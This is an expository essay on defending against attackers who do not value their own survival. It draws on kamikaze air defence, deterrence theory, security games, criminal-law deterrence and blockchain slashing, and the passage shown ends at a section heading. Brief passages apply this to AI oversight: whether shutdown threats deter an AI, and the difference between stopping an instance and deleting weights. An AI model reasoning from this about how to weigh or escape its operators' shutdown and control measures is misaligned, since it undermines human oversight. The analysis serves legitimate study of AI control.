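# Oversight and defence against adversaries who do not value their own survival

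## What a defence assumes when it expects an attacker to fear death or shutdown

Deterrence discourages an attack by changing what the attacker expects to result from it, and much of it relies on the attacker's wish to stay alive and free. The Japanese pilots who began crashing their aircraft into American ships in organised units in October 1944 seemed to have given up that wish. Until then, anti-aircraft fire had protected the ships partly by scaring pilots off. According to the *Antiaircraft Action Summary*, a secret bulletin issued by the headquarters of the United States Fleet on 30 April 1945, this "psychological value" had driven away a large share of potential attackers but was "inoperative" against a suicide plane.

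The guns worked as before. They destroyed or deflected more than half of the suicide planes that attacked, and a plane that they neither shot down nor crippled almost always hit its ship. The fleet had lost the part of its protection that came from attackers' fear. Prison sentences, armed guards, nuclear arsenals and an operator's power to switch off an AI system can all lose that part of their protection against a survival-indifferent attacker, which is one that makes the same choice whether or not it faces death, capture or shutdown. How much protection is left depends on how the defence works and on exactly what the attacker does not mind losing.

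### Punishment, denial and prevention

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, supplied much of the vocabulary of deterrence in a 1959 Princeton monograph and in his book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He distinguished two kinds of deterrence, one of which, deterrence by punishment, discourages an attack by threatening to harm something the attacker values. Coleman, in *Deterrence*, gives the everyday example of a would-be criminal who drops a plan for fear of arrest and punishment.

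A deterrent threat works only if the defender can harm something the attacker values more than what it expects to gain by attacking. The attacker must also believe that this harm will follow if it attacks and will not follow if it holds back. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argue in *Deterring Terrorism* that states can deter many terrorists. They compare deterrence to a bargain because the attacker has no reason to comply unless it believes that complying will spare it the threatened harm.

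Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, so it doesn't require threatening the attacker. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a parked car. Cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat make the theft look unrewarding, and the thief moves on to an easier target.

Physical prevention stops an attack whatever the attacker believes or wants. A hidden immobiliser in the same car, for example, keeps the engine from starting even if the thief does not know about it and fears nothing.

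Snyder's own word for the contrast with deterrence was defence. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes him as writing that deterrence works on the enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces the enemy's "capability" to do damage. Snyder's defence is a little wider than physical prevention, because it includes limiting the harm from an attack that gets through. More recently Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, have argued that strategists should treat denial as a strategy in its own right, apart from its use as a deterrent. In their scheme a defender can destroy the means of attack in advance, block the attacking force on its way, blunt it during the engagement, or reduce the effect of whatever damage it does. The Allied commandos who sabotaged heavy-water plants to hold up the German nuclear programme were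 doing the first of these, and their success did not depend on anyone in Berlin losing heart. (Zilincik and Sweijs are interested in discouragement too, and much of their article concerns the emotions that denial produces.)

A single anti-aircraft gun can serve all these purposes, which shows why, as Snyder admitted, no absolutely sharp line separates punishment from denial. The gun threatens a pilot who hopes to fly home with death, which is punishment, and with a wasted sortie, which is denial. When a shell strikes the aircraft, the gun prevents the attack, whatever the pilot was thinking. The Navy's phrase "psychological value" covers both threats, so "inoperative" may be too strong. The same bulletin reports that suicide pilots, often inexperienced and in poorly armed planes, made every effort to avoid American fighters. They had accepted that they would die but still feared being stopped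 before they reached their targets.

Dutter and Seliktar (2007), in *Martyr or Not to Martyr*, reach a compatible conclusion about suicide bombing by theoretical argument. Of the kinds of deterrence they compare, denial through passive defences and restricted access to targets seems to them the most effective, though they concede that the subject needs far more research. Trager and Zagorcheva set out, and then argue against, the objection that if an attacker wants the goal badly enough, even a small chance of success is worth taking, so the likelihood of failure deters no better than the likelihood of death. The disagreement is about whether the attacker minds wasting the attempt. Of the three, only physical prevention does not depend on the answer.

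### The symmetric opponent

A defender who treats an opponent as symmetric assumes that both sides fear the same losses, above all their own destruction. The nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union is the standard case. *Navigating Deterrence* (Goldman, 2015) calls mutual assured destruction in some respects the "apotheosis" of the logic of deterrence.

Under mutually assured destruction, each side has enough well-protected nuclear weapons to devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Whoever strikes first will be destroyed in return, so a government that wants its country to survive does not strike. The protection depends entirely on the opponent wanting to survive and believing that retaliation would come, because nothing in the arrangement stops a missile in flight.

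The assumption that an attacker fears death seemed safe because nuclear war would plainly be terrible for everyone. CNAS (2018), a Washington research institute, recalls President Kennedy's remark during the Cuban missile crisis that even the fruits of victory would be "ashes in our mouth". American deterrence policy assumed that Soviet leaders saw victory in much the same way. The assumption also shaped what scholars chose to study. Zilincik and Sweijs observe that Cold War strategists thought about deterrence mainly in terms of nuclear weapons, and so paid more attention to punishment than to denial. Later planners therefore inherited a theory developed most fully for opponents with a great deal to lose.

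Symmetry here concerns what the two sides fear, not how strong they are. Swan ties threats of punishment to an adversary "of relatively equal strength", but a small state is a symmetric opponent in this sense if its rulers want to keep their capital and their lives, while a powerful state is not if its rulers would welcome its destruction. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 similarly treated two separate difficulties as one. In the passage that Goldman quotes, it held that traditional deterrence would fail against terrorists whose soldiers "seek martyrdom in death" and whose best protection is "statelessness". Only the first difficulty concerns motive. Statelessness makes it hard to find someone to retaliate against, which would hamper punishment even if every terrorist feared death.

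Under nuclear deterrence, fear restrains the defender as well as the attacker. Yamashita points out that a defender may hesitate to carry out a devastating retaliation when the other side can answer in kind, which makes the threat less believable.

### Four attackers who look alike

The crew below cannot tell from a pilot's dive through gunfire why he keeps going, because at least four states of mind would produce the same dive.

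An attacker may want to live but be willing to die for a goal he values more, such as sinking a carrier. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly define a terrorist's motivation as the extent to which he values political goals over other ends such as life, liberty and property. The Navy's bulletin attributed a collective version of this reasoning to the Japanese, for whom self-destruction was justified if it eliminated more of the enemy's men and equipment. An attacker of this sort wants his death to achieve something. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that people willing to die in an attack that was sure to succeed may be unwilling even to begin preparing one that might fail.

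An attacker may also be indifferent to his own survival. If two plans were equally likely to succeed, he would not care which one let him survive. It is hard to know how common this is, because people who believe they will die anyway behave the same way. By late 1944, the Navy judged that anyone flying a Japanese aircraft was "slated for certain death sooner or later". Such a pilot might badly want to live and still gain little by turning back. A threat to kill him should come with an offer of survival if he turns back, and he has no such offer. Goldman makes a related point about Libya in 2011. The intervention began as an attempt to deter Muammar Qaddafi from a massacre, but it may have convinced him that his only choices were to fight to the end or surrender unconditionally.

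An attacker who seeks death sees it as part of the reward. Threatening to kill him would, if anything, encourage him, whereas being captured alive might be a loss. He can still care how he dies. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Davis and Jenkins (2002) judged that martyrdom in a "stymied mission" lacks the appeal of death in a spectacular success.

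The attacker may also fear death as much as anyone but misjudge the odds, perhaps because he underestimates the guns or never understood the warning. The strategist Keith Payne, whom Goldman cites, raised this objection to Cold War planning, arguing that a challenger may discount or misunderstand even a brilliantly presented threat. Clearer warnings can correct the mistake, but they won't stop someone who understands the danger and attacks anyway. A defender who takes a badly informed attacker for a fanatic may abandon a threat that a plain demonstration would have made effective.

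The badly informed attacker is therefore not indifferent to his own survival, even if he looks reckless. The attacker who seeks death is not strictly indifferent either, because he wants to die, but a defence that relies on threatening to kill him works no better than it would against an indifferent attacker.

An attacker who accepts, disregards or seeks death can still be rational and act on calculation, because rationality in this sense concerns how people pursue their ends and does not require them to put survival first. An attack has four possible outcomes: the attacker reaches the goal and lives, reaches it and dies, misses it and lives, or misses it and dies. An attacker who accepts death for the goal ranks them in that order. One who is indifferent to death ranks the two successes equally, above the two failures, which he also ranks equally. One who seeks death ranks success with death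 first. Each of these rankings is consistent, and an attacker who holds one can weigh chances and choose means to fit it.

Deterrence theory does not require perfect reasoning. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who says the main lines of the theory need "much less than full rationality"; costs and benefits need only influence the decision sufficiently. They also cite Robert Pape's finding that groups took up suicide tactics because those tactics had proved remarkably successful at coercing liberal democracies, which implies calculation. Davis and Jenkins agree that terrorists are not irrational, but add that some live in a closed world and tolerate drastic conflicts between their beliefs and obvious facts. An attacker with false beliefs will misjudge what an attack can achieve, but he may still respond to a change in what he expects. This does not prove that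 any particular bomber or pilot reasoned well, since most of the evidence Trager and Zagorcheva draw on is about groups, and they say expressly that it need not hold for every individual.

### Who dies and who decides

A group that loses a member in every attack usually still intends to survive, and the people behind an attacker can be cautious even if he is completely indifferent to death. Davis and Jenkins describe al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logisticians, recruiters, foot soldiers and sympathisers, and they expect these people to respond to different pressures. A foot soldier may be willing to die, and the organisation may be willing to let him, but its leaders care a great deal about whether the mission succeeds and are in some ways averse to risk. A financier "living the good life" has more to lose than the bomber he pays for. *Global Counterterrorism*,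 a paper on deterrence and terrorism, adds that the leaders of such groups have to recruit, train, arm and fund their followers, and a state can act on each of those needs.

The Japanese case also shows that the man who dies in a suicide attack need not be willing, so a threat has to affect whoever decides on the attack. The Navy understood that the first suicide pilots were volunteers. Prisoners later reported that commanding officers had "volunteered" whole squadrons, and in the end the Japanese drafted squadrons outright. The bulletin also includes a single report of a pilot whose feet were manacled to the rudder controls. That pilot might have been very afraid of the guns, but his fear would have made no difference because the decision was no longer his.

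Sin (2024) writes in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that two decades of research have separately examined the different people involved in terrorism, from leaders and financiers to ideologues and supporters in the wider community, so that a state can fit its deterrent to each. Deterring one of them may do little to deter the rest. Trager and Zagorcheva note that frightening off individual recruits weakens a group only when recruits are scarce, and that this was true only to a limited degree in the terrorist networks of their time. A group can also care intensely about things that a bomber's death does not put at risk, above all its cause. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore propose that states threaten the political goals of highly motivated groups instead of their members' lives. This is still deterrence by punishment, which requires only that the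 attacker value something the defender can reach.

"Survival" is ambiguous for an AI model. It can mean that an instance (one running copy of the model) keeps running, or that the weights (the stored numbers from which an operator can start another copy) still exist. Stopping an instance leaves the weights intact, so a threat of shutdown may mean stopping one instance or deleting the weights.

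## How punishment and interception enter an attacker's choice

Economists who study crime usually treat an offender as weighing a crime's likely gains against its likely losses, an approach that owes much to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. The same calculation gives a rough measure of what a defender loses when an attacker no longer minds failing.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an attacker is considering one target. A successful attack would gain him R, an attack that the defence stopped would cost him P, and staying home is worth 0. Coverage, written c, is the probability that an attack on the target meets a defence that stops it. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 1 − c, and its expected value to the attacker is

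(1 − c)R − cP

He stays home if this comes to zero or less, which happens when

c ≥ R/(R + P)

The condition assumes that an attacker who would only break even does not attack. The coverage needed depends only on the ratio of P to R. If the attacker would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, coverage of one half is enough to deter the attack, and if it would lose nine times as much, one tenth is enough.

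Now suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 4 to the attacker, and that he would lose 10 if he failed. Deterring him requires coverage of 10/20, or 0.5, at the more valuable target and 4/14, or about 0.29, at the other. These add up to less than 1, so one guard can deter both attacks by choosing where to stand at random each day, with these probabilities. This works even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as he cannot predict where the guard will be on a particular day.

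If P is 0, the required coverage is R/R, which is 1 for both targets. Any chance of success makes the attack worth trying, so the defender needs two guards, one at each target at all times. The target worth 4 now needs as much protection as the one worth 10.

A penalty reduces the number of guards needed by more as the number of targets grows. With ten targets worth 10 each and a penalty of 90 for being caught, one guard can deter attacks on all of them by spending a tenth of his time at each. Without the penalty, the defender needs ten guards.

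Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, a paper on the economics of cryptocurrencies, explains this saving with the example of a bank robber. The robber must overcome the bank's guards and then the police they call in, and he also risks prison. To deter him, these obstacles and the risk of prison must together outweigh what he could steal. One police force can protect many banks as long as robbers do not attack them all at once, and one court system can deter many crimes by being ready to punish them. Without police or courts, each bank's guards would have to make robbery unprofitable by themselves, and the cost of security would rise in proportion to the amount at stake.

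Coverage that is too low to deter an attack can still physically prevent it. With P at 0 and only one guard, the attacker will certainly attack one of the two targets. The guard does best to spend five days in seven at the larger target and two at the smaller. This limits the attacker's expected gain to about 2.9 at either target, the lowest that any division of the guard's time can achieve.

### What an attempt costs

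Even an attacker who does not mind failing may mind the cost of trying. Attempt cost, written k, is what the attacker or the group behind him gives up by trying at all, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It might be an aircraft, a trained recruit or a year of preparation. Subtracting k from the expected value of the attack changes the condition to

c ≥ (R − k)/(R + P)

and with P at 0 this becomes c ≥ 1 − k/R.

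An attempt cost of 4 lowers the required coverage to 0.6 for the larger target and 0 for the smaller, which is no longer worth attacking even if unguarded, so one guard is enough again. An attempt cost of 0.1 hardly helps, because the targets still need coverage of 0.99 and 0.975. The table shows the coverage that deters both attacks under different assumptions, and its last column gives the total number of guards.

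| Cost of failure (P) | Attempt cost (k) | Coverage, target worth 10 | Coverage, target worth 4 | Guards needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.975 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

A single guard can deter both attacks once the attempt cost reaches about 2.9. A penalty alone has to be larger, with P at about 6.3, because the attacker faces the attempt cost on every attempt but the penalty only when the defence stops him.

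In a suicide attack, k includes the attacker's own death, since he expects to die whether or not he reaches the target. Suppose a pilot values sinking a ship at 10 and his own life at 8. He is willing to die for a certain success, but coverage of 0.2 is enough to deter him. A pilot who places no value on his life and has nothing else to lose is deterred only if coverage is 1. The first pilot illustrates Trager and Zagorcheva's suggestion that someone willing to die for a sure success may not be willing to die for a doubtful one.

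The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. If the defence stops a share c of attempts and each attempt costs k, he needs 1/(1 − c) attempts on average to succeed once, at an expected cost of k/(1 − c). If each attempt costs 0.1 and the defence stops 98 in every 100, he can expect to make fifty attempts and spend 5 on a target worth 10, so the campaign is still worthwhile. Software that an attacker can copy may bring the cost per attempt down to about this level.

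Repetition works against an ordinary criminal. Stigler (1974, first published 1970) points out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if the chance of detection is p for one offence, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. A thief who fears prison therefore has reason to steal rarely and take a lot each time. An attacker who does not fear prison has no such reason, and repetition raises his chance of succeeding at least once, though he spends k on each attempt.

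Deterrence by denial therefore works only when the attacker has few attempts or cares about failing. It does not deter someone who enjoys the attempt for its own sake (a negative k) or who would rather die in a failed attack than stay home (a negative P). Such attackers find the attack worth making even at full coverage, so the defender can only stop it physically.

### Patrols that the attacker can watch

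The guard who chooses his post at random is a small example of a Stackelberg security game. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), the basic assumption is that the defender, or leader, commits to a randomised patrol, and the attacker, or follower, studies it before picking his best response. Researchers have used the model to plan real patrols, and the paper gives ARMOR, a program that randomises security schedules, as a key example.

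A defender may not know how carefully the attacker has watched its patrols. The paper finds that, under a natural restriction on the game, the best patrol against a watchful attacker is also part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The defender can then use that patrol without knowing how much the attacker has seen. The result also held in most of the games tested without the restriction, but it failed when the attacker could hit several targets.

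A thin patrol may deter attackers for a while if they overestimate its coverage. In October 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level above 0.08 per cent. Deaths and serious injuries on the roads fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few years. *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a research review for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses a study by Ross, who suspected that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their risk of being caught until they learned otherwise from experience. In 1970 the police gave only one breath test for every 2 million vehicle miles.

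Mistakes about payoffs can do more damage than mistakes about what the attacker has seen. The guard who believes the attacker would lose 10 by failing spends half his days at the larger target, two in seven at the smaller and the rest at home. If the attacker actually loses nothing by failing, he attacks the larger target and succeeds half the time, and the guard loses 5 on average. The guard could have cut this loss to about 2.9 by also guarding the larger target on the days he stayed home. Those extra days would have made no difference against the attacker he expected.

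The defender can also be wrong about R. A building he considers minor may be a symbol to the attacker, worth 12 instead of 4. Even if the attacker would still lose 10 by failing, the building now needs coverage of about 0.55, so guarding it two days in seven is too little. Deterrence then fails even though the attacker fears failure as much as the defender supposed.

According to *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022), Kiekintveld and colleagues designed patrols in 2013 for defenders who know only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs. Pita and colleagues had already dealt with attackers who reason imperfectly, and Nguyen and colleagues later combined several kinds of uncertainty in one method. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extended the interval approach to games with several moves and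 found that the optimisation problem grows no faster with the size of the game than when the payoffs are known.

Another approach is to minimise regret, the gap between what the defender loses with the patrol he chose and what he would have lost had he known the attacker's payoffs. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes ARROW, a method that looks for the patrol with the smallest worst-case regret.

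Suppose the guard of the two targets knows only that P is either 0 or 7. If P is 0, his best patrol spends five days in seven at the larger target and two at the smaller. If P is 7, that patrol leaves the smaller target worth attacking, and he loses about 2.9 on average when a different patrol would have deterred attacks on both targets. A better compromise is to spend seven days in eleven at the larger target and four at the smaller. This patrol deters the attacker if P is 7. If P is 0, the guard loses about 3.6 on average, only about 0.8 more than the least he could lose.

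An attacker's choice also depends on their attitude to risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models a defender and an attacker who must choose before they know the conditions that affect their payoffs, and each may be more or less cautious about bad outcomes. When the model was applied to data from Lobéké National Park, where the defender protects wildlife, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, which led the defender to reallocate patrols. By the same reasoning, a defender who expects a cautious attacker may spread patrols too thinly to deal with one who doesn't care about bad outcomes.

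Robust planning limits the harm from a wrong guess about the attacker, but it cannot deter an attacker whom no patrol could deter. If P and k are both 0, a single guard still loses about 2.9 on average, however well he plans.

### When the next crime adds no penalty

The deterrence condition applies to each further step in a crime, and P is whatever that step adds to the punishment. An attacker can therefore fear punishment a great deal and still have a P of 0 for his next crime. In Stigler's example, a state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, so someone who has committed the assault faces no further penalty if he goes on to kill. Likewise, a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000". Both cases lack what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that comes from a larger penalty for a worse offence.

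Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, tried to measure this effect in California. The title is an old saying about the same problem, in which a thief who will hang for stealing a lamb may as well steal a sheep. California's "three strikes" law of 1994 doubled the normal sentence for a new felony if the offender had one strike. If he had two, any felony, even a minor one, brought at least 25 years to life. In Iyengar's data, the median sentence for third-strike offenders rose from about one year to 26 for theft and from 4 years to 21 for robbery, so robbery, which involves force, no longer brought a longer sentence than theft.

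Her model of an offender's choice has the same parts as the condition above: a gain from success, a penalty for failure and a cost of trying. It predicts that a flat penalty will reduce the number of people who commit crimes but increase the share of them who choose violent ones.

To test this, Iyengar used 17,264 arrest records from Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco between 1990 and 1999. She compared people who had the same past offences in a different order. On her reading of the law, only certain felonies, such as burglary, could start the count of strikes, but any felony could then add to it. Someone convicted of burglary and then theft would have two strikes, but only one if the theft came first. The order had not affected sentences before 1994, so she attributed any change in the difference between such people to the law.

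The probability of reoffending within two years fell by 9 percentage points for people facing a second strike and by 14 points for those facing a third. Among those who reoffended, the share choosing a violent crime rose by about 4 points in the second-strike group and 10 points in the third-strike group. Robbery became more common and burglary less so. Murder did not increase, which Iyengar thought reasonable because premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty. She also found that more of the repeat offenders committed their new crimes outside California.

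These figures could mean that burglars turned to robbery. They could also mean that the law deterred burglars but not robbers, which would raise the violent share of crime without anyone becoming more violent. Iyengar concedes that she cannot cleanly separate the two explanations, but argues that at least some offenders switched. For example, a larger share of the rapes and assaults in her records came with charges of burglary or theft, which suggests that offenders had become more willing to use violence during a property crime.

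More seriously, Open Philanthropy argues that Iyengar misread the law. Only serious or violent felonies counted as strikes, so a theft after a burglary would not have added one, and both men in her example would have had a single strike. If this is right, the people she compared faced the same penalties, and the differences between them are not evidence of the law's effect. Her working paper had also not gone through peer review. The study is therefore weak support for marginal deterrence, though the logic of marginal deterrence does not depend on it.

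The same review re-examined Helland and Tabarrok's earlier study of the California law, which compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried twice for strikeable crimes but convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. Those with two strikes had only about 15 per cent fewer arrests a year, even though a further felony could have brought them roughly four times as long in prison. In Open Philanthropy's reanalysis, nearly all of the difference came from drug offences, and there was little sign of an effect on violent or property crime, although the estimates were imprecise. A fall mainly in drug offences would raise the violent share of the remaining crime even if nobody switched to violence.

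If penalties cannot rise, a defender can still make worse attacks more likely to fail. Stigler notes that a state pursues larger crimes more tenaciously, so the chance of punishment rises with the size of the crime. Where the authorities monitor every offence at the same rate, any difference in expected punishment has to come from the penalties. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, conclude that, in this case, the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm they do, and that the state should leave some very minor acts legal. California moved in this direction in 2012, when its voters ended terms of twenty-five years to life for non-violent third offences.

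### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Increasing a penalty also stops adding deterrence once the penalty exceeds what the wrongdoer has to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who cause accidents and cannot pay for the damage. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he will lose $30,000 either way. Similarly, a power company with assets of a hundred million dollars may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. In the deterrence condition, P is therefore the smaller of the penalty that the law sets and what the offender has to lose. A fine of 90 for attacking a target worth 10 would deter at coverage of 0.1, but if the attacker owns only 2, the defender needs coverage of about 0.83.

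In Shavell's model, people who are liable for every accident they cause take no care if their assets are low enough. Above that point, they take more care as their assets grow. A negligence rule, which makes people liable only if they were careless, does not change how the poorest behave, but it leads people to take the efficient level of care at a lower level of wealth.

Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs 1 and halves the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If the owner must pay for every accident, the precaution saves him 5 per cent of his assets on average, so he takes it only if he has more than 20. Under the negligence rule, taking the precaution frees him from liability altogether and saves him 10 per cent, so he takes it if he has more than 10. A weak threat is therefore more effective when good behaviour removes it entirely, which fits the earlier comparison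 of deterrence to a bargain.

Shavell (2005) later examined rules that require people to own a minimum amount or carry liability insurance before they take part in a risky activity. A minimum-assets rule ensures that everyone who takes part has something to lose, much as some computer networks require deposits that participants forfeit for cheating. Insurance instead brings in a company that has something to lose. In the 1986 model, an insurer that can observe how careful its customers are charges the careless ones more. If the insurer cannot observe this, insurance may make matters worse, because customers no longer bear the full cost of an accident.

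A judgment-proof offender may still fear punishment. He may value money as much as anyone but have none for a court to take. A state can threaten him with prison instead, but that threat will fail if he puts no value on his freedom.

### Attackers who are almost indifferent

Hardly anyone is completely indifferent to failure, so P may be exactly 0 for very few real attackers. Trager and Zagorcheva answer critics who believe that terrorists value their political ends far above anything a state could threaten. Even if those critics are right, this only makes P small compared with R.

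A small P barely changes the number of guards needed. For the targets worth 10 and 4, raising P from 0 to 0.1 reduces the requirement from 2 guards to 1.97. A P of 1 reduces it to 1.71, but the defender still has to hire two because guards come in whole numbers. Complete indifference is probably rare, but an attacker who is not completely indifferent saves the defender a guard only if he would lose something comparable to what he hopes to gain.

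It matters more when coverage is already high. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest penalty that deters at a given level of coverage:

P ≥ R(1 − c)/c

To be deterred at coverage of one half, the attacker must stand to lose as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding. At 0.9 the loss need only be a ninth of the gain, and at 0.99 about a hundredth. A threat too weak to deter attacks on a lightly guarded target may therefore be enough to protect a well-guarded one. At full coverage, even a trivial loss is a reason not to attack, but someone with nothing to lose might keep trying, and the defence would have to stop him each time.

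A defender who relies on a weak threat has to be sure of his interception rate. If he believes his checkpoint stops 99 attacks in 100 and it really stops 90, the penalty he needs is eleven times as large as he thinks, and an attacker who knows the true rate and minds failure only slightly will attack despite the threat.

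## Computer networks that tolerate any motive, and networks that rely on deposits

A shared ledger is a list of transactions that many computers copy and update together, with no central authority to settle disputes. The main danger is that some computers will get the others to accept contradictory versions, which would let someone spend the same money twice. Designers can build the ledger to withstand a certain share of misbehaving computers, whatever the attacker's motive. They can also require participants to post deposits that they lose if they cheat, but this deters only attackers who mind losing their deposits.

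### Four generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The generals stand for computers, and the traitors for computers that send conflicting information to different parts of the system. Traitors do not have to follow the loyal generals' agreed procedure and "may do anything they wish". The original concern was malfunctioning equipment, which has no motives for a designer to influence. Computer scientists now call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault.

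The problem reduces to one commander sending an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

Three generals cannot do this if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". He cannot tell whether the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But a lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat for the same reason. So if the commander is a traitor and sends them different orders, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

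Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If a loyal commander orders an attack and one lieutenant lies about it, each loyal lieutenant still hears "attack" twice and "retreat" only once. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on his orders truthfully. They end up with the same three versions, so they make the same decision even if he gave them different orders.

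Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than a third of the generals can be traitors. For example, if six generals could cope with two traitors, then three people could cope with one traitor by each playing the part of two generals, because the traitor would control only two of the six. But three people cannot cope with one traitor, so six generals are too few to cope with two.

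This result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, and that the recipient knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message has not come. Lamport and colleagues showed that if the generals can also sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, they can cope with any number of traitors. However, a recipient can tell that a message is missing only if he knows how long to wait. If delays may be arbitrarily long for an unknown period, the limit for a ledger that must both stay consistent and keep running is again a third, even with signatures.

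The one-third limit follows from the way votes overlap. Suppose a ledger accepts an entry once two-thirds of the participants have voted for it. Any two groups of that size share at least a third of the participants. If fewer than a third are faulty, the groups share at least one honest participant, who will not vote for contradictory entries, so the ledger cannot accept both. An attacker with 34 per cent of the votes could get two contradictory entries accepted by voting for both and persuading half of the honest participants to support one and half the other, since each entry would then have 34 + 33 = 67 per cent of the votes.

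Byzantine fault tolerance is a motive-independent guarantee. It holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as the attacker controls fewer than a third of the participants.

### When anyone can join

A company that keeps copies of a database on its own servers can estimate the chance that a third of them will fail together. No such estimate is available for an open network such as Bitcoin, because anyone can join anonymously and one person can pose as thousands. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden explain in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) that open networks therefore give participants influence in proportion to something costly. This is computing power in proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, and the amount of the network's own currency a participant has deposited in proof of stake.

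The limit on faulty participants then becomes a limit on the share of computing power or currency that an attacker controls, and an attacker with enough money can buy more than that share. Budish argues that Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, made a mistake by carrying over the older idea of security as a threshold. In an open network, a designer also has to ask what an attacker would gain by crossing the threshold.

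Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency network, changed from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022. Its participants, called validators, each deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and vote on new blocks of transactions. If a validator provably breaks the rules, the network destroys some or all of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. The standard offence is signing two conflicting blocks, which the signatures themselves prove. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) point out in *STAKESURE* that slashing also makes bribery more expensive, since a validator that takes a bribe and joins a failed attack loses its deposit.

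### When cheating can be made expensive

Budish and colleagues ask when a network can make an attacker pay without harming anyone else. They define an attack as making honest participants confirm contradictory transactions, and call it cheap if the attacker suffers no economic loss afterwards. A collapse in the currency's price makes the attack expensive, but honest holders lose as well. They therefore look for networks that are "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", meaning that, if prices stay the same, the attacker always loses part of his investment and honest participants lose none of theirs.

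If honest participants may go offline without warning, no network can guarantee that it will punish an attacker with half the resources and spare the honest participants. The attacker can ignore an equally powerful honest group and build its own version of the ledger, as if that group had gone offline. When the attacker later publishes this version, newcomers cannot tell which group was honest, so any rule that punished the attacker could equally punish the honest group.

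If honest participants are always online but message delays have no known limit, an attacker with only a third of the resources can escape punishment. For example, the participants might be split into three equal groups, where the attackers can talk to two honest groups that cannot hear from each other. Each honest group has to carry on without the other, because waiting for a group that may have failed could stop the ledger for good. The attackers help each honest group confirm a different history, and they sell their own deposits in both histories, so they have none left to slash by the time the honest groups compare records.

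Slashing can work if honest validators stay online and can always reach one another by some means within a known time, perhaps days or weeks. Under these conditions, Budish and colleagues designed a proof-of-stake network that is expensive to attack as long as the attacker has less than two-thirds of the stake. Every contradiction leaves proof of who caused it, and withdrawals take long enough for the proof to reach all honest validators before the attacker can take his money out. The honest validators then agree on a corrected ledger in which the attacker has lost his deposit. An attacker with two-thirds of the stake no longer needs any honest votes to confirm a block, and no network that keeps running when just under a third of its validators fail can be guaranteed to punish him.

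Even when slashing works, a large attacker may keep much of his stake, because he needs to cheat with only a third of the total and can behave honestly with the rest. An attacker with 40 per cent of the total can keep a sixth of his stake, and one with 60 per cent can keep four-ninths.

### What "expensive" promises

Budish and colleagues call an attack expensive if it leaves the attacker with less in the network than he put in. They deliberately leave out what he might gain elsewhere, for example from spending the same money twice or betting that the currency will fall, so an expensive attack can still be profitable.

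The deposit works like an attempt cost in the deterrence condition, because the attacker loses it even if the attack succeeds. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) values the stake in Ethereum at roughly a hundred billion dollars. On that figure, a third of the stake is about 33 billion, which would deter a thief who expected to steal one billion. An attacker who did not mind losing the money would still lose it, as the theorem guarantees, but the loss would not deter him. Nor does the theorem guarantee that his attack will fail, since he loses the deposit for having caused a contradiction.

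### The Goldfinger attacker

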